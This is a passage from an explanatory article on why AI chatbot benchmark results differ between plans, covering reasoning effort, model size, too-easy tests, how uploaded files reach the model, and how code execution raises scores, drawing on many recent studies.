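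Differences between plans can also offset each other. A stronger model might gain five points while the app's instructions or tools lose five, leading the tester to conclude that the plans are equivalent. The physics test suggests that the app alone can make this much difference. According to Polverini and Gregorcic, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT-4 both ran on GPT-4, yet Copilot scored 25.8% and ChatGPT-4 scored 42.4%. They suspect that Microsoft and OpenAI had tuned the model differently or given it different standing instructions. The 16.6-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o, which used different models.

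### More reasoning from the same model

The effect of reasoning effort is easier to measure through the API, where a tester can change the setting without changing the model. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) presents a benchmark of language skills that covers 53 models in 82 configurations. Of its comparisons, 27 are between the same model with and without reasoning.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the translation task, a model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages, then translates the result back into English in a separate request. Three other models compare the two English versions and rate how much of the meaning survived. In the grammar task, a model reads a sentence in one of 30 languages and answers only yes or no to whether it contains an error. Professional linguists wrote the sentences and kept those that at least two of five test models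 got wrong.

Reasoning improved translation scores in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised grammar scores for most models but lowered them for a few. The grammar scores use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and −1 for answers that are always wrong. Half of the sentences contain errors, so a coefficient of 0.20 corresponds to about 60% correct if the model makes both types of mistake equally often.

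| Model | Grammar score without reasoning | Grammar score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.03 at medium effort, 0.07 at high |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.07 | 0.16 at medium effort, 0.18 at high |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.20 | About 0 |

For the two GPT models, most of the gain came from turning reasoning on. The difference between medium and high effort is within the benchmark's margin of error, since Burkert and colleagues advise against interpreting differences below about 0.05. Someone whose plan already includes medium effort might therefore gain little on this task from a plan that adds high.

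Grok 4.20's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% with reasoning, and two Mistral models lost even more on the coefficient. The researchers checked whether the reasoning models had just ignored the instruction to answer in one word. Grok often had, but another model could recover the intended answer in every case, and more of those answers were wrong. The same three models translated better with reasoning. A company that tested Grok on translation and then used the same setting to check grammar would have made its grammar checking less accurate.

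Reasoning effort can have opposite effects even within a single test. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 21 physics questions about relative motion that had never been online. Between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026, the researchers gave each model every question 30 times, as an image. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with reasoning off, and 85% to 86% when they repeated the test at medium and high effort.

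The average conceals large differences between questions:

- On a question about a pendulum in free fall, GPT-5.2 had misapplied the physics. It went from 60% with reasoning off to 100% at both medium and high effort.
- On a question about a liquid on a frictionless slope, it rose from 7% to 60% and then 90%.
- On a question about a drone crossing a river, it stayed near zero at every setting. GPT-5.2 misread the drone's path in the drawing and then applied the correct physics to the wrong path, so more reasoning didn't help.
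- On two other questions with difficult drawings, it did better at medium effort than at high.

The comparison has two limitations. Users can't set the temperature in OpenAI's API while reasoning is on, so the randomness of the answers may have changed along with the reasoning effort. The prompt also asked for a step-by-step derivation in every condition, so GPT-5.2 worked through some of the problem in its answer even with reasoning off. Without that instruction, turning reasoning on might have made a bigger difference.

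The result also shows how easily a tester can mistake reasoning effort for model quality. Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning at its default high level, scored 89% on the same questions, 15 points more than GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. When GPT-5.2 had reasoning on, the gap fell to about three points.

Higher effort also uses many more tokens. On the grammar task, GPT-5.5 produced 84 times as many output tokens at high effort as it did without reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about 790 times as many at its default setting as at minimal effort, and its score rose from 0.19 to 0.30. In an app that limits computing power, as Gemini now does, a user who got such a gain would probably reach the limit sooner.

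### Larger and smaller models of one family

In the eye medicine test, model size affected accuracy more than effort did. At high effort, GPT-5-mini answered 29 more of the 260 questions correctly than GPT-5-nano, but the full GPT-5 answered only six more than mini. Upgrading from a plan with the smallest model would have made an obvious difference, though a subscriber who moved from mini to the full model might not have noticed any.

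On the relative-motion questions, Tufino and colleagues found that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% and the larger Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and Pro did not beat Flash on any question. About three quarters of the gap came from two questions with drawings that Pro often misread, so the result doesn't mean that Flash is better at physics in general. Google had withdrawn that version of Pro by the time the researchers tried to repeat the test at a different temperature, so they used its successor at medium effort. Flash still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

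Price doesn't reliably predict quality across companies either. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 102 physics questions with images. Scores ranged from about 21% to 76%, and the more expensive models did not always do better. In M-GATE, the rank correlation between the cost of a run and its score was 0.71 for translation but only 0.44 for grammar. On the grammar task, Claude Opus 4.6 with adaptive reasoning cost about $240 to run and scored 0.17, while Gemini 3.5 Flash at minimal effort cost 23 cents and scored 0.19.

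Paying is therefore most likely to raise accuracy when the free plan uses a much smaller model or little reasoning, and when its mistakes come from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. If the model misreads an image, a more expensive plan may give the same wrong answer after a longer wait.

### Tests that are too easy to show a difference

A paid version can only correct mistakes that the free version makes. In the eye medicine test, GPT-5 answered 247 of 260 questions correctly at low effort, so high effort could add at most 13 correct answers, and it added four. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) evaluated five chatbots on the tests and exam questions from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu. All five beat the average student. They often got full marks on the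 longer programming tasks, and a paid upgrade could not have raised those marks.

Burkert and colleagues found that an easy test can hide much of the difference between two models. On their difficult grammar sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 and GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 0.18. On sentences that the linguists had written but not selected for difficulty, the scores were 0.94 and 0.90, a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.18. Someone who needs a model to catch ordinary mistakes could reasonably choose the cheaper one, but the easy sentences would be the wrong test for a publisher that needs to catch subtle mistakes.

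A comparison can also fail to show a difference because the two models agree on almost every question. In *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in Solving the Polish Centre for Medical Examinations (CEM) Gastroenterology Examination*, both models got the same 101 of 120 questions right and the same 15 wrong. Only GPT-5 was right on three others, and only GPT-4o was right on the remaining one. The researchers reported no significant difference (*p* = 0.625).

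The exam could not have shown a significant difference, because the statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the questions on which the models differ, and there were four. Even if GPT-5 had won all four, the *p*-value would have been 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Getting below that threshold takes at least six such questions, all in one model's favour. The exam therefore provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 is better at gastroenterology, although a reader could easily take "no significant difference" to mean that the models are equally good.

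Multiple-choice questions tend to raise scores, because a model can recognise or guess an answer that it couldn't have produced. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same news questions to six chatbots with and without a list of options, for 850 paired results from a single day in April 2026. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70% to 71% without them. The study did not compare plans, but the error rate was about twice as high on open questions, which would give a paid version more room to improve on a free one. Open questions also let a chatbot say that it doesn't know, and the free and paid search tools differed most in this respect.

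## How an attached file reaches the model and what can be lost

Most of the comparisons above used questions that fit in a message or a single screenshot. When a question depends on a long report or a workbook, the score also depends on the software that handles the file before it reaches the model. The upload can appear successful whether that software passes on the whole file, only its text, a few passages, or just the output of a program run on it.

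### Five routes into the model

A 40-page PDF annual report might contain ordinary paragraphs, a bar chart and a scanned letter. One way to pass it to a model is text extraction, in which software copies the characters stored in the file and drops everything else. The model then receives the paragraphs but not the bars of the chart. The scanned letter is a picture of text, so it is also lost unless the software runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into characters.

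Software can instead give the model an image of each page. Page images preserve charts, layout and handwriting, but they often use more tokens than plain text, and small print can become illegible if the software shrinks the pages.

With direct insertion, the text or images go into the context window next to the user's question. With retrieval, software cuts the document into passages, stores them in a search index and shows the model only those that match a search phrase. If the search misses the passage with the answer, the model responds without it.

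The fifth route is loading the file into Python. The file stays in the sandbox, and the model receives only what its programs print. For the 4,000 customer orders, a program might print the column names, the first five rows and the average for each region. Most of the rows never reach the model, so it can report the averages but would miss a strange comment in row 2,317.

Products combine these routes. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as of June 2026, the route depended largely on the file type. ChatGPT extracted the text from Word, PowerPoint and plain-text files, usually sent spreadsheets to Python, and passed JPG and PNG files to the model as images. For a PDF attached to a message, it used both the text and the images.

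A file's format can therefore change the result. ChatGPT Enterprise opened a table of transactions in Python if it was a CSV file, but treated the same table as ordinary text if it was a JSON file, unless the user asked for code. A chart inside a Word document was lost unless the user converted the document to PDF first.

### Dividing 110,000 tokens among several documents

According to the Enterprise guide, the models had a context window of 128,000 tokens, and ChatGPT inserted up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly. If all the documents together came to less than 110,000 tokens, the model received them in full. If a single document was longer, ChatGPT inserted the first 110,000 tokens, and the model could reach the rest only through the search index. The conclusions of a 150,000-token report would normally be in the part that was not inserted.

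For several documents that together exceeded the limit, ChatGPT divided the space in two steps. It first split 55,000 tokens evenly among the documents. It then divided the other 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document was still left over. For *n* documents that are all longer than the equal share, the number of tokens inserted from document *i* is

inserted*ᵢ* = 55,000 / *n* + 55,000 × *r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)

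where *r*ᵢ is what remains of document *i* after the first step. Suppose a user attaches three documents of 20,000, 60,000 and 120,000 tokens. Each gets 55,000 / 3 ≈ 18,333 tokens in the first step, which leaves 145,000 tokens to compete for the second 55,000. The figures below are rounded.

| Document length | Equal share | Left over | Proportional share | Total inserted | Portion of the document |
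|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,333 | 1,667 | 632 | 18,966 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 18,333 | 41,667 | 15,805 | 34,138 | 57% |
| 120,000 | 18,333 | 101,667 | 38,563 | 56,897 | 47% |

The model receives about 18,970, 34,140 and 56,900 tokens directly from the three documents and can reach the remaining 90,000 only through search. Even the shortest document is cut by about 1,030 tokens, although there was room for five documents of that length. The 60,000-token document would also have fit in full if attached alone. A tester who uploads three documents together may therefore get a worse answer about one of them than a tester who uploads only that document.

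How well search makes up for the missing text depends on the question and the model. According to the guide, GPT-series models ran one search per message, while the o-series, OpenAI's earlier line of reasoning models, could run two or three. One search may be enough to find a company's policy on early retirement. A question about early retirement, parental leave and overseas transfers probably needs three, so a model limited to one could miss two of the policies even though all three are in the file.

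These details are best read as an example of how such a system works, because OpenAI warned that they could change without notice, and the references to the o-series suggest that parts of the guide were already old in June. The guide does show that a successful upload doesn't mean the model received the whole file. ChatGPT accepted text documents of up to 2 million tokens, and 110,000 tokens is only 5.5% of that.

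### The same file on different plans, routes and dates

In June 2026, ChatGPT could see charts in PDFs only on the Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*, which listed Free, Pro, Team and Edu accounts as excluded. On all other plans, ChatGPT extracted the text and discarded any images, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*. If a Pro subscriber paying $200 a month asked about a bar chart in a PDF, the model never received the chart. The subscriber could have shown it the chart by uploading a screenshot instead.

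By early December, OpenAI's upload page described ChatGPT reading text, charts and diagrams in PDFs, and did not limit this to particular plans. ChatGPT may still leave out images in PDFs saved as project files or as background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT. For questions about a chart, OpenAI recommends attaching the PDF directly to the chat.

The API handles files differently again. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, as of November 2026, the model receives both the extracted text and an image of every page for PDFs, but only the text for Word and PowerPoint files.

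| File | ChatGPT Enterprise, June 2026 | Other ChatGPT plans, June 2026 | ChatGPT, December 2026 | OpenAI API, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF attached to a message | Text and images | Text only | Text and images | Text and page images |
| PDF saved in a project | Text only | Text only | Images may be missing | Not applicable |
| Word document with a chart | Text only | Text only | Image support not specified | Text only |

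If a tester found in June that ChatGPT Plus could not read charts in PDFs, and in December that it could, the change in file handling would be enough to explain the difference. The result would not show that the model had improved, though it may well have. File handling would also have affected a comparison between ChatGPT and the API in June, because the API supplied page images that most ChatGPT plans left out.

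Spreadsheets lose more through the API's ordinary file input, which reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. If the 4,000 orders are in date order and spread evenly over a year, the first 1,000 cover January to March. The question was about the third quarter, so the model would receive none of the relevant rows. Even though the developer attached the complete file, the model would have little more to work with than it had for the free user who only described the table. For this kind of analysis, OpenAI recommends a separate tool that runs code.

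Default settings can differ between two models. The API has a setting for how much detail a PDF's page images contain. If it is left on automatic, GPT-5.6 and later models get high detail and earlier models get low detail. A test of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.6 on reports with small print would therefore give the newer model more detailed page images, unless the tester set the same level for both. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *File inputs* did not include this setting, so an unchanged script written then and run again in November could send different images.

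### Replacing an image with a description

In studies that gave a model a substitute for the original input, the substitute was not always worse. A description can replace an image only if it mentions what the question asks about. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) compared model-written descriptions with the labelled objects in a standard set of photographs and reports a 69% match when the exact name of the object had to appear. The descriptions probably missed fewer objects than this suggests, because "sofa" would count as a miss if the label was "couch". But even a complete list of objects would leave out most of what is in a picture, such as which cup is in front of which.

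When the text does contain the necessary facts, models can do better with it than with the image. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) measured how often ten models recovered from a mistake in their written reasoning when they had evidence to check it against. The evidence was either an image or equivalent text: a description of a scene, a table of the data in a chart, or the original wording of a maths problem. Even though the comparison covered only items that a model could solve in both forms, average recovery was higher with text on all three kinds of item, by 8.6 to 35.5 percentage points. At the widest gap, the models recovered 50.1% of the time with the image and 85.7% with the text.

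A tester who describes a picture in words may be making the task easier, because they have already examined the picture for the model and have probably mentioned the details that matter. Such a test measures how well the model reasons about facts, and the score is weak evidence of how it would do with the picture itself.

Many exam studies compare questions that have figures with questions that don't, which is weaker evidence because the questions themselves differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions, 171 of which depended on a figure. On text-only questions, all four scored 82% to 84%. On questions with figures, GPT-5 scored 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54%. The models' scores differed much more on questions with figures, but those questions may also have been harder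 in other ways. The researchers also ran every model through Perplexity's website, so they could not tell how much of each figure reached the model.

### Page images against extracted text

A better design keeps the question the same and changes only the form of the document. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with two GPT and two Gemini models from early 2026, giving each model the document as page images, as text from an OCR system, or as both. One set of documents consisted of short technical support articles, with questions that nearly always required looking at a screenshot or diagram. The other was MMLongBench-Doc, a public benchmark of 135 longer PDFs such as reports, papers and manuals.

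For documents of up to 50 pages, accuracy was higher with images than with text. Average accuracy on the support articles was 63.0% with text, 69.8% with images and 72.3% with both. On the longer PDFs, it was 57.1% with text, 65.6% with images and 64.2% with both. The researchers acknowledge that OCR errors may explain part of the gap, so a better text extractor might narrow it.

Giving a model both images and text did not always help. On the longer PDFs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.0% with images alone and 62.3% with both, about the same as with text alone. On the support articles, adding text to the images raised GPT-5.4's score by more than five points. Sending both, as OpenAI's API does for PDFs, may therefore help one model and hurt another.

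Images and text also led to different mistakes. Models answered 19% to 25% of questions correctly with one form but not the other, depending on the model and the collection. For GPT-5.4 on the longer PDFs, the figures imply that roughly 14% of questions were answered correctly only with images and 6% only with text. Changing a document's form can therefore change whether the model answers correctly on a fifth of the questions, while moving the average score by less than nine points.

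Images lost their advantage when documents were too long to send in full as images. Because of the providers' limits, the researchers sent at most 50 page images per request, so a model received only part of a longer document. At 100 to 150 pages, accuracy with images fell to about 42%, while accuracy with the full text stayed near 58%. Since the models had not received the later pages as images, these results don't show that models read text better than images. Images were also slower and more expensive. With whole documents, 100 questions cost $2.78 on average with images and $1.48 with text.

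### Original PDFs, whole documents and retrieved pages

Sending the original file can produce worse results than sending extracted text. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same documents in several forms. The documents came from MMLongBench-Doc and from LongDocURL, which has 396 documents that tend to be longer. The token counts are averages per question for successful requests.

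| What the model received | Accuracy, MMLongBench-Doc | Tokens | Accuracy, LongDocURL | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PDF | 52.2% | 80,000 | 41.4% | 150,000 |
| All pages as images | 47.7% | 32,000 | 36.0% | 44,000 |
| Extracted text | 40.4% | 21,000 | 59.5% | 51,000 |
| Extracted text with layout | 48.0% | 27,000 | 58.2% | 61,000 |
| Five retrieved page images | 50.8% | 7,600 | 64.4% | 7,400 |
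| Pages opened by the model with tools | 62.5% | 20,000 | 65.9% | 21,000 |

On MMLongBench-Doc, accuracy was about 12 points higher with the original PDF than with plain extracted text. Anthropic's API gave the model a picture of every PDF page as well as its text. On LongDocURL, accuracy was 18 points lower with the original PDF, mainly because very long PDFs exceeded the API's limit and the failed requests were scored as zero. Accuracy with the original PDF was 42.6 points lower on documents of 125 to 150 pages than on those of 50 to 75 pages. Splitting the long PDFs into parts and combining the answers did not recover the loss.

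Retrieving only five page images, using a search system that compares pictures of pages with the question, gave about the same accuracy as the original PDF on the first benchmark and much better accuracy on the second. It also used less than a tenth of the tokens. The best results came when the model could choose which pages to read, which figures and tables to enlarge, and what text to search for. It typically needed only two such steps. However, two small open models did worse with these tools on MMLongBench-Doc than when they received every page.

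Retrieval works only if the search finds a page with relevant evidence. Ak and colleagues measured how often the first five results included at least one such page. Averaged over the two benchmarks, keyword search found one for 69.8% of answerable questions and the best image search for 91.4%. With keyword search, the model therefore received none of the evidence for about three in ten answerable questions.

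The rest of a document may not matter much once the search has found the evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 gained little or nothing from more surrounding text when the retrieved passages already contained the answer, though the result varied strongly between models. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reviews older studies that also disagreed. In one, a Llama 2 model with simple retrieval matched a version that read the full document. In another, GPT-4 did better with full documents but used far more tokens. Retrieval is also poorly suited to tasks that need the whole text, such as writing a summary or listing every contradiction in a contract.

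Text-only retrieval can lower scores on questions about images. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) used 697 questions from the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators. The system added relevant passages from reference documents as text, without any figures. With passages of a fixed size, accuracy rose by 15.0 points on the 561 text questions and fell by 8.8 points on the 136 questions with a figure. Accuracy on the whole exam rose by about 10 points, so the loss would not be visible in a report of only the total. Splitting the documents by section instead avoided the loss but did not improve accuracy on the figure questions.

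### Spreadsheets against pasted tables

Direct comparisons between attaching a workbook and pasting the same table into the chat are hard to find. The available studies mostly compare ways of turning a workbook into text, so they show what a pasted table leaves out but not how much an attachment would add in an app such as ChatGPT.

*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, converted every workbook into comma-separated text. The conversion kept each formula's result but not the formula itself. It also removed bold type, colours and borders, which people in finance use to mark subtotals and separate funds. A model reading the text could count money twice by adding a subtotal to the rows it summarises. But the researchers attribute most of the errors to reasoning that would fail in any format, so attaching the original workbooks might not have helped much.

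Pasting a large table can also make it harder for a model to find the right cell. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that may return the wrong value when asked for row 3, column 4 of a table with 100 rows and 5 columns. In *From Rows to Reasoning* (2026), retrieving only the relevant parts of a sheet worked substantially better than pasting everything. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% to 87% of questions correctly with retrieval, and 89% to 91% with a compressed version of the sheet.

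Models usually handle a table better as text than as an image. *RealHiTBench* (2025) converted complex tables into several text formats and into images, and models did better with the text. Adding the image to the text sometimes helped with complicated layouts. Very large tables either didn't fit in an image or became too blurred to read.

Models can score higher when documents are converted in advance than when they receive the original files, so providing the originals doesn't always show the most a model can do. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests agents on questions about a large collection of company-style documents, the best agent answered 48.1% of questions correctly. Converting the collection first with a document parser from the software company Databricks raised performance to as much as 56.4%.

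### What benchmarks with real files measure

Some benchmarks use real work files, and their scores combine several abilities that a text-only test leaves out. GDPval, which OpenAI published in October 2025, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A task might ask for a slide deck based on a spreadsheet and a set of notes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67.7% of the tasks require at least one reference file and that one task has 38. On a public subset of 220 tasks, professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

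A model could score low because it failed to open the files, find the relevant information, do the work or produce a usable document. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the professionals rated 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the expert's. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but often lost because of formatting. Later models are much stronger, so these figures are out of date, but they show how the setup contributes to a score.

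Patwardhan and colleagues did not give all the models the same setup. They ran Claude through its app to include its new file-creation feature, and they gave OpenAI's models web search, code execution and additional software libraries. Claude's advantage on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides may therefore come partly from Anthropic's file software.

GDPval also tested GPT-5 with instructions cut to 42% of their original length. The shorter instructions left out context such as where to find certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model can therefore have the file it needs and still do poorly because it doesn't know which part to use.

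The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result as readily as a professional's. The agent can fail a project because it cannot open a design file or save its work in the right format, even if the model understands the assignment.

Tests that measure only reading make it easier to locate the problem. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested the products themselves in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, uploading real Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the web between 2 April and 18 May 2026. On questions about the contents of Word files, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.5%, GPT-5.5 Thinking 68.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.3%.

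The details suggest that some of the content never reached the models:

- GPT-5.5 scored 6% on hyperlinks and 17% on page headers, while Claude scored 100% on hyperlinks.
- Gemini scored close to zero on comments, headers, footers and highlighting in Word, and exactly zero on images embedded in Excel files.
- GPT-5.5 and Gemini both scored about 40 points lower on long Word files than on short ones. Claude stayed between 81% and 96% at every length.

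A page header is no harder to understand than a paragraph, so a model that answers questions about paragraphs but almost none about headers probably did not receive the headers. The drop on long files is consistent with software inserting only part of a document, although the study did not test this. Shaik and colleagues also found that more thinking made no measurable difference on questions requiring professional analysis. GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1% and 59.8% at all four thinking levels, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about two to four points higher.

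### Errors on images that did arrive

Models also make mistakes with images they have received. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, consists of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues published results for 18 models in November. They sent complete, uncropped images through the API and gave the models no tools. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

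Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of failed cases the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. A language model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second model from another company put the share of perception errors at 72%.

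More reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues tested each question in four similar versions and measured how often a model got all four right in four tries each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Similarly, GPT-5.2 misread the drawing in the earlier drone physics question at every effort level.

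The 73% share of visual errors can't be generalized to all AI errors, because more than half of the questions include an image and the researchers selected questions that at least one model had already failed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive judgements about pictures, traced a lower share, 53% of 8,573 failed attempts, to perception and 41% to inferring something that the picture did not show directly. Both results imply that a tester can't assume a model has understood a chart just because it received the chart.

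A model can read the text in an image correctly and still use it differently than if it had come as text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested what models do when a passage contradicts what they learned in training. A model could react differently depending on whether the passage came as text or as an image of the same text. To rule out poor reading, the researchers asked the models to copy out the text in the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that used the two formats differently, copied the text almost perfectly, with a similarity of more than 99 out of 100.

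### A check that separates missing from unused information

The same copying test can help anyone who wants to know why an answer about a file was wrong. Before the test, the tester adds a made-up word or number to the part of the file that the question depends on, for example a label in a chart or an extra row near the end of a table. The tester then does three things, each in a new chat:

1. Attach the file and ask for the added detail, without giving any hint of what it is.
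2. Attach the file and ask the real question.
3. Ask the real question without the file, with the necessary facts typed into the message.

| Added detail | Answer with the file | Answer with typed facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Wrong | Right | The information did not reach the model |
| Found | Wrong | Right | The model received the information but misread or overlooked it |
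| Found | Wrong | Wrong | The model had the facts but reasoned or calculated incorrectly |
| Not found | Right | Right | The model may have guessed or known the answer already |

For the customer orders, the tester could add an order from an invented region called "Velmora" as row 3,950 and ask which region appears only once. A system that reads only the first 1,000 rows couldn't name it. If the model finds Velmora but gives the wrong average for the third quarter, the problem is in the calculation or in the choice of rows. The region's name has to be invented because a model could guess a realistic one such as "West".

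The last row of the table needs a separate control. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian school exams, repeated its questions with the image removed and with an unrelated image in its place. If a model scores about as well with the wrong picture as with the right one, the questions don't measure whether it can use pictures. An evaluator can run the same check on documents by attaching last year's report instead of this year's.

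Retrieval can make the check misleading. Asking for the invented word may make the system search for the passage containing it, even though the real question would have triggered a different search and missed that passage. After asking the real question, the tester can ask the model in the same chat to quote the passage that supports its answer, then look for the quotation in the file. If the model quotes the right passage but its answer is wrong, the passage did reach the model. If it can't quote the passage, or quotes a different one, the tester can paste the right passage into the chat and ask the question again.

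## How running code raises scores

Even when the model receives the complete file, it still has to calculate the answer correctly. With code execution, it can run a program to do the arithmetic.

### The loop

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *ReTool*, for a research model they trained themselves:

1. The model reasons in text until it reaches a step it can program, then writes the program between two markers.
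2. At the closing marker, the software around the model pauses it and sends the program to the sandbox.
3. The sandbox runs the program and returns the output, or an error message if the program fails.
4. The software adds this result to what the model has written so far, and the model continues from there. It can write another program or give its final answer.

The model receives only what the program prints, but that includes error messages, so it can correct its mistakes. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a program failed because it called a function the model hadn't defined. After receiving the error message, the model wrote a new version that included the definition, although its training data contained no examples of such corrections.

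Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a longer example in *R1-Code-Interpreter*. The task was to rearrange three stacks of lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time. The model first wrote a search program that followed one sequence of moves to its end before trying another, but the sandbox stopped the program after 60 seconds. The model then wrote a second program that tried the most promising moves first, and this produced a list of moves. Before answering, the model wrote a third program that replayed the moves and confirmed that they reached the goal.

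Chen and colleagues allowed five programs per question. With a limit of one, the same model would have produced only a timeout, so any description of the configuration should include these limits.

### An exact count in text and in code

In the earlier example of 4,000 customer orders, a user might ask how many third-quarter orders from the North were above $150. If all the rows fit in the context window, the model has all the data it needs to answer.

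Without code, the model has to check the rows one at a time. If it writes just ten tokens per row, to note the order and whether it counts, the answer takes 40,000 tokens. Small error rates also add up. If the model judges each row correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 4,000 right is

0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. At 99.99% per row, the chance is still only 67%. Two errors can cancel out, so the final count will be right slightly more often than this, but nobody should rely on it.

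With the file in the sandbox, the model can write this instead:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv", parse_dates=["date"])
match = ((orders["date"].dt.quarter == 3)
         & (orders["region"] == "North")
         & (orders["amount"] > 150))
print(match.sum())
```

The program takes fewer than a hundred tokens and would be the same length for four million rows. If the date column is called "Order date", the program stops with an error that names the missing column, and the model can correct the code and try again.

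The model's code still has to define the third quarter correctly and use the right columns. A program that applies the wrong condition returns a wrong count without an error message.

### Solutions that fit only as programs

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) present two theorems comparing a model that can only write text with the same model connected to a tool such as Python.

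The first theorem is about how likely a model is to produce a particular solution, meaning the whole sequence of tokens that leads to the answer. Lin and Xu pick a small threshold ε and look at the set of solutions that a model produces with at least that probability. They then imagine a problem whose solution contains the output of a random oracle, an idealised function that assigns every input a random string of *m* bits and always gives the same string for the same input. A model with access to the oracle can look the string up. A model without access has to guess it, so

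*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × 2⁻ᵐ

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the solution *y* with the tool and *q*(*y*) is the probability without it. For a string of 256 bits, the last factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. There is then a threshold that the solution meets with the tool and misses without it. The model with the tool loses nothing in exchange, because it can always ignore the tool and write what the text-only model would have written.

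The proof is sound, but the problem is artificial because it relies on a random oracle, which is an idealised hash function. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 follow published steps that a model could in principle work through without running code. The second theorem covers this kind of case by limiting the number of tokens.

The token budget *B* includes the question, everything the model writes and everything the tool returns. A strategy, which here means an algorithm for solving the problem, is feasible if the model has some chance of writing it out in at most *B* tokens. A Python loop over *N* numbers costs a few dozen tokens whatever *N* is. In words, the model has to write out every step, so at *c* tokens per step it runs out of budget once

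*N* > *B* / *c*

Whatever the token limit, some problems are therefore too large for the written version but not for the program. Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. At ten tokens per row, a model would get through about 1,600 of the 4,000 orders before reaching that limit.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- **The tool always returns the same output for the same input.** This is true of most calculations in Python, but not of a web search.
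- **The underlying model is the same with and without the tool.** Many published comparisons don't meet this condition.
- **The program does not grow with the problem.** If the orders are in a file, it doesn't. If the model has to copy 4,000 rows into the program first, the program is as long as the table and most of the saving disappears. Code execution is therefore worth much more when the tester also attaches the file.
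- **Only tokens count.** A short program can run for years, and the sandbox will stop it long before that.

The second theorem also concerns strategies, not answers. Adding up the numbers from 1 to *N* one by one becomes infeasible in text as *N* grows, but a model that knows the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 gets the sum in a few tokens. A strategy counts as feasible even if the model would use it only once in a billion attempts. The theorems establish what a model can do with code, but not how often it does so or whether it sometimes uses code when plain reasoning would have worked better.

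Lin and Xu tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they trained to use Python while solving maths problems. They gave it 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. The trained model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the 512) that the original text-only model never solved. The text-only model solved only about nine (1.8%) that the trained model did not.

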